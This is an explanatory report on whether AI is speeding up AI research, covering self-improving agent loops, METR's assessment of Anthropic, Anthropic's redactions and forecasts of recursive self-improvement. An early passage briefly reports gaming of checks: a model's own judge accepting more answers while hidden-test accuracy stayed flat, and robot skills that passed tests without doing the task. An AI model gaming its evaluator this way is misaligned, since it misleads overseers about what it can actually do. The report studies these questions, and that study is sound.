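A fixed language model limits what better software can achieve. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent from their SWE-bench run, the agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, up from 50% with the model used in the search. The original agent solved only 19% with the newer model. The model and the software around it depend on each other, so a loop that changes only the software may stall until a better model is available. If the loop also trained the model, each iteration would take much longer.

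Loss of variety can stop progress much sooner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their system that had no archive and always built on its latest agent. On the paper-review task, its typical score stayed at zero, while the full system reached 71%. Without an archive, one bad change affects every later agent, because the system can't go back to an older one and try something else.

Tests can also stop being informative. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that, when progress stalls, changes which tests it uses or how closely it analyses the results. This helps if the model still has weaknesses that the old tests missed, but not if it has already learned all it can from that kind of training.

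In other cases, the score that guides the loop keeps rising but the ability it is meant to measure doesn't. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics experiment, new skills repeatedly passed the system's tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

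Some of the apparent gains may come simply from using more computing. *Dalek* cites a study comparing systems that evolved their own software with ordinary agents that had the same budget and used the extra computing to work longer on each task. The evolving systems did not consistently do better, and their improvements carried over poorly to new tasks. Only 37% of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined included a matched-budget comparison.

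Most of this evidence also comes from fields where computers can easily check the results. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them, the evaluator was an automatic test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a known result. Eight fields had no such loop. Models already know a fair amount about economics, history and philosophy, for example, but these fields have no automatic way to tell whether new work is good.

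People still control the expensive steps in some of these systems. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), an AI agent diagnoses problems in a model's training, rewrites its own tools and proposes the next training run, but a person has to approve the run before it starts.

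## How much is AI speeding up AI research at the laboratories?

An AI company is a self-improving system in which researchers, models and computers together build the next model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own models' contribution to this work, but most of the figures describe AI's share of the work, not the pace of progress. The most direct estimate of the pace came in November from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The estimate doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

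### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, and that its engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024. According to Tom's Hardware, the essay also reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test described there, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures.

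In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that, by the same index, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's week and Claude does 80% of that work. That frees 24% of the week, so the researcher can do about 1.3 times as much. If checking Claude's code takes up half of the freed time, the researcher can do only about 1.14 times as much, even though Claude's share of the coding hasn't changed.

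A share can also understate the gain, because AI lets people attempt work they would otherwise have skipped. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) quotes an Anthropic researcher who said the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

The eightfold rise in code is more informative than the 80% share because it measures output. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that the rise implies coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. To illustrate, suppose a researcher's output depends on code, with a weight of one-third, and on everything else the job involves. Eight times as much code then doubles the researcher's output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one-half, output rises 2.8-fold.

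Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is really fourfold, and the first of those figures drops from 2 to 1.6. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's report of September 2026, groups the company's internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them and reports how often its models succeeded with and without help. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of the year they could complete tasks of roughly 15 minutes unaided 80% of the time. July was no better than the seven-month average.

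This is far below what benchmarks suggest. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that are three hours long, and Naam extrapolates from other test scores that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same at about four hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had forecast about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain fully.

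OpenAI's data are good evidence that its models can't yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence about how much they speed up research. A model that needs a minute of help on a four-hour task fails a test of unaided work, but it may still have saved its user most of those four hours. Researchers may also give models harder tasks as they improve, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models became more useful.

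### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the pace directly. Anthropic invited METR to do the study, and a small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

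*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic shared. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing used for training, the efficiency of training methods over time, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the company's own analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

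The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the length of the coding tasks a model can complete. The index can therefore rise linearly while task length grows exponentially. If the index rises by 14 points a year, task length doubles about every four months. At 28 points a year, it doubles about every two months.

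METR compared the slope of Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. The later data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

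The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, although Rodriguez notes that almost every version came out near 2. Taking unpublished evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team members disagreed with one another.

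METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but the timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused it, because a fast-growing company changes many things in the same few months. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from the use of AI, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

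Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called staff estimates of their own productivity very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. In these informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

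METR also looked for bottlenecks likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of ideas, data, and computing for training or experiments. It found no significant ones, but it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of several possible bottlenecks changed as it learned more during the study. The finding also concerns a company whose supply of computers keeps growing, so it doesn't settle whether the self-improvement loop could speed up on a fixed supply.

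### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say where Anthropic had made redactions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

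Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

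The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Companies also choose their own evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. However, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed.

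### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic had published several lower figures in the preceding months. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. It had become less confident that the speed-up was below two times because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the *system card* for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing its tests of the model. It gave a figure of 1.7 times in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

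Most of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from newer data. METR used the same kind of index as the Haiku card but included the latest unreleased models. As a result, a few recent models strongly influence the estimate, and the next few could raise or lower it again.

The August report is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. Its public version said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR's analysis of the private figures gave a factor of 1.97, close enough to 2 to concern anyone who treats that as a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

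That threshold matters because Anthropic has promised stronger protection against theft of its models, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, by the time it gets there. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to become so. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to, for example, faster growth in computing.

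Comparing a company's current pace with its past pace can give a different answer from comparing it with the pace it would have now without AI. By METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. Anthropic is then going 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with the claim that AI hasn't doubled the pace.

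Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed it, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

### Did the pace really double?

Ord makes the strongest published objection to reading the benchmark scores as a doubling in the pace of progress. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a jump in ability that doesn't recur each year. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, of which 5 came from this jump. The other 14 points are 1.4 times the old rate, and 1.4 is also Ord's estimate from the real scores. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in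 Two* had raised the same possibility when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and suggested that later models might return to a slower pace.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic didn't let it publish, rather than on the scores. METR says this redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair answer if you trust METR, but readers can't check the evidence themselves. Ord's reading of the public scores is at least as natural as METR's.

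The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. Catching up is usually easier than leading, so a company can double its pace without the best models improving any faster. Tadepalli, who wrote GovAI's analysis of efficiency and capability, tried to check METR's result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but said he came away convinced.

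The best score on Epoch AI's own index, which covers released models from many companies, has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024, by about 14 points a year since that September. If AI is making the whole industry much faster, the index doesn't yet show it. But the index excludes the three unreleased Anthropic models, and thezvi observes that, without them, someone could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. If METR is right, Epoch's index should rise faster once companies release models of that quality. If it keeps rising at the same rate, the catching-up explanation would be much more plausible.

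The index might overstate or understate real progress. It could overstate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI learns fastest on those. METR adds that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. The index could also understate progress, because a test score can't show how much a model has improved once the model answers nearly everything correctly. Scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have recently solved famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

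### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computing, it must have multiplied researchers' productivity by much more than two. Cotra works this out in three steps.

First, a model's ability depends on both software and the computing used in training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is triple its earlier rate. With other plausible proportions, the multiple might be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

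Second, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra gives labour and experimental computing equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. With computing fixed, research input then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the input takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the higher pace, AI has to provide even more help to maintain it. Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold gain in labour, though she considers this very uncertain. She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and typing, which would achieve much more than having ten times as many employees.

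Her second step depends most on an unproven assumption. If labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, tripling research input takes 27 times as much labour. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labour and computing start out in balance, no amount of labour can more than double research input. A true doubling of the overall pace would then require something else, such as more useful experiments or faster growth in the computing available for them. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments.

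Cotra observes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff report, but the agreement adds little because METR considered those reports weak. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely. It set a demanding standard for such a gain, under which Anthropic would have to be just as happy losing all AI if its staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour.

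The published multiples answer different questions, and people easily confuse them.

| Estimate | What it applies to | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's total output, from coding agents alone, spring 2026 | Kwa |
| About 12 times | Staff's own view of their productivity, October 2026 | Anthropic employees, in informal polls |
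| About 10 times | Research labour needed to explain a doubled pace | Cotra |
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | METR |
| 1.4 times | The same growth, allowing for the size of Mythos's training run | Ord |

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI doubles the pace of research, the loop may not be able to keep accelerating by itself. In the model by Wu and her co-authors, it can do so only if the combined strength of the loops reaches 1. Their rough calculation puts it below 1, though rising. The calculation multiplies several elasticities together, so an error in any of them affects the result. The effect of AI on research is probably the hardest to determine, as the spread of estimates in the table suggests.

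Naam's view that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself implies a strength today of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04% and so on, for a total of 1.25%. More generally, a loop of constant strength k multiplies outside improvements by

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k),

as long as k is below 1. Naam's range therefore gives a multiplier of 1.11 to 1.25. If outside inputs such as computing and staff keep growing steadily, the loop raises the rate of progress by the same factor, and progress then continues at the new rate without accelerating further.

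METR's central figures imply a stronger loop. If Anthropic is going 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, then 1/(1 − k) is 1.6 and k is about 0.4. The loop would need to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. Ord's figure of 1.4, with the same 80% attributed to AI, gives a k of about 0.23, only just outside Naam's range. So much of this disagreement depends on whether Mythos was a one-off jump.

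These calculations assume that the loop has settled into a steady state, which a single year of data can't show. Even in a weak loop, agents that can code for hours might cause a burst of progress while a company learns to use them, in which case 0.4 is too high. It is too low if the latest models have not yet had their full effect, which may be the case. The loop's strength can also rise as AI takes over more tasks, and METR reports signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months.

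Naam relies heavily on the difference between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real research. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, and says it already has in some games. He doubts this will carry over to research that takes people weeks or months, much of which has no quick test of success. OpenAI's 15-minute figure supports him on autonomy. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, so the loop can get stronger before AI can work alone for long.

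### Forecasts based on these figures

The fastest forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year and, if the acceleration continues, might make the next two years' worth in six months, another two years' worth in three months, and another in six weeks.

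METR's data show one slope before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. That fits both a single step up and the beginning of a curve, so the data don't show such a series. Such a series would also need the generation time to keep falling. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training a month or two apart. At that rate, a six-week period would fit only one or two new models, which would have to provide two years of progress.

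Other forecasts extrapolate the share of work that Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends the trend in Anthropic's index and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already leads. The last tasks to be automated could well be those that need the best judgement, and by Amdahl's law even a small share of unautomated work would limit the overall speed.

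Several researchers shortened their forecasts after reading METR's assessment. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the result makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year. In *AI 2027*, a speed-up of the size METR found arrives in early 2027, so by that measure events are a few months ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

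Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion in the near future. He doesn't rule out AI that improves itself without human help, though he thinks runaway growth would require a major conceptual breakthrough. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He made his argument before METR published its assessment. If Anthropic's scores stay on the steeper slope for a year without another unusually large training run, that would be strong evidence against his estimate. A return to the old slope would leave little support for Cotra's extrapolation.
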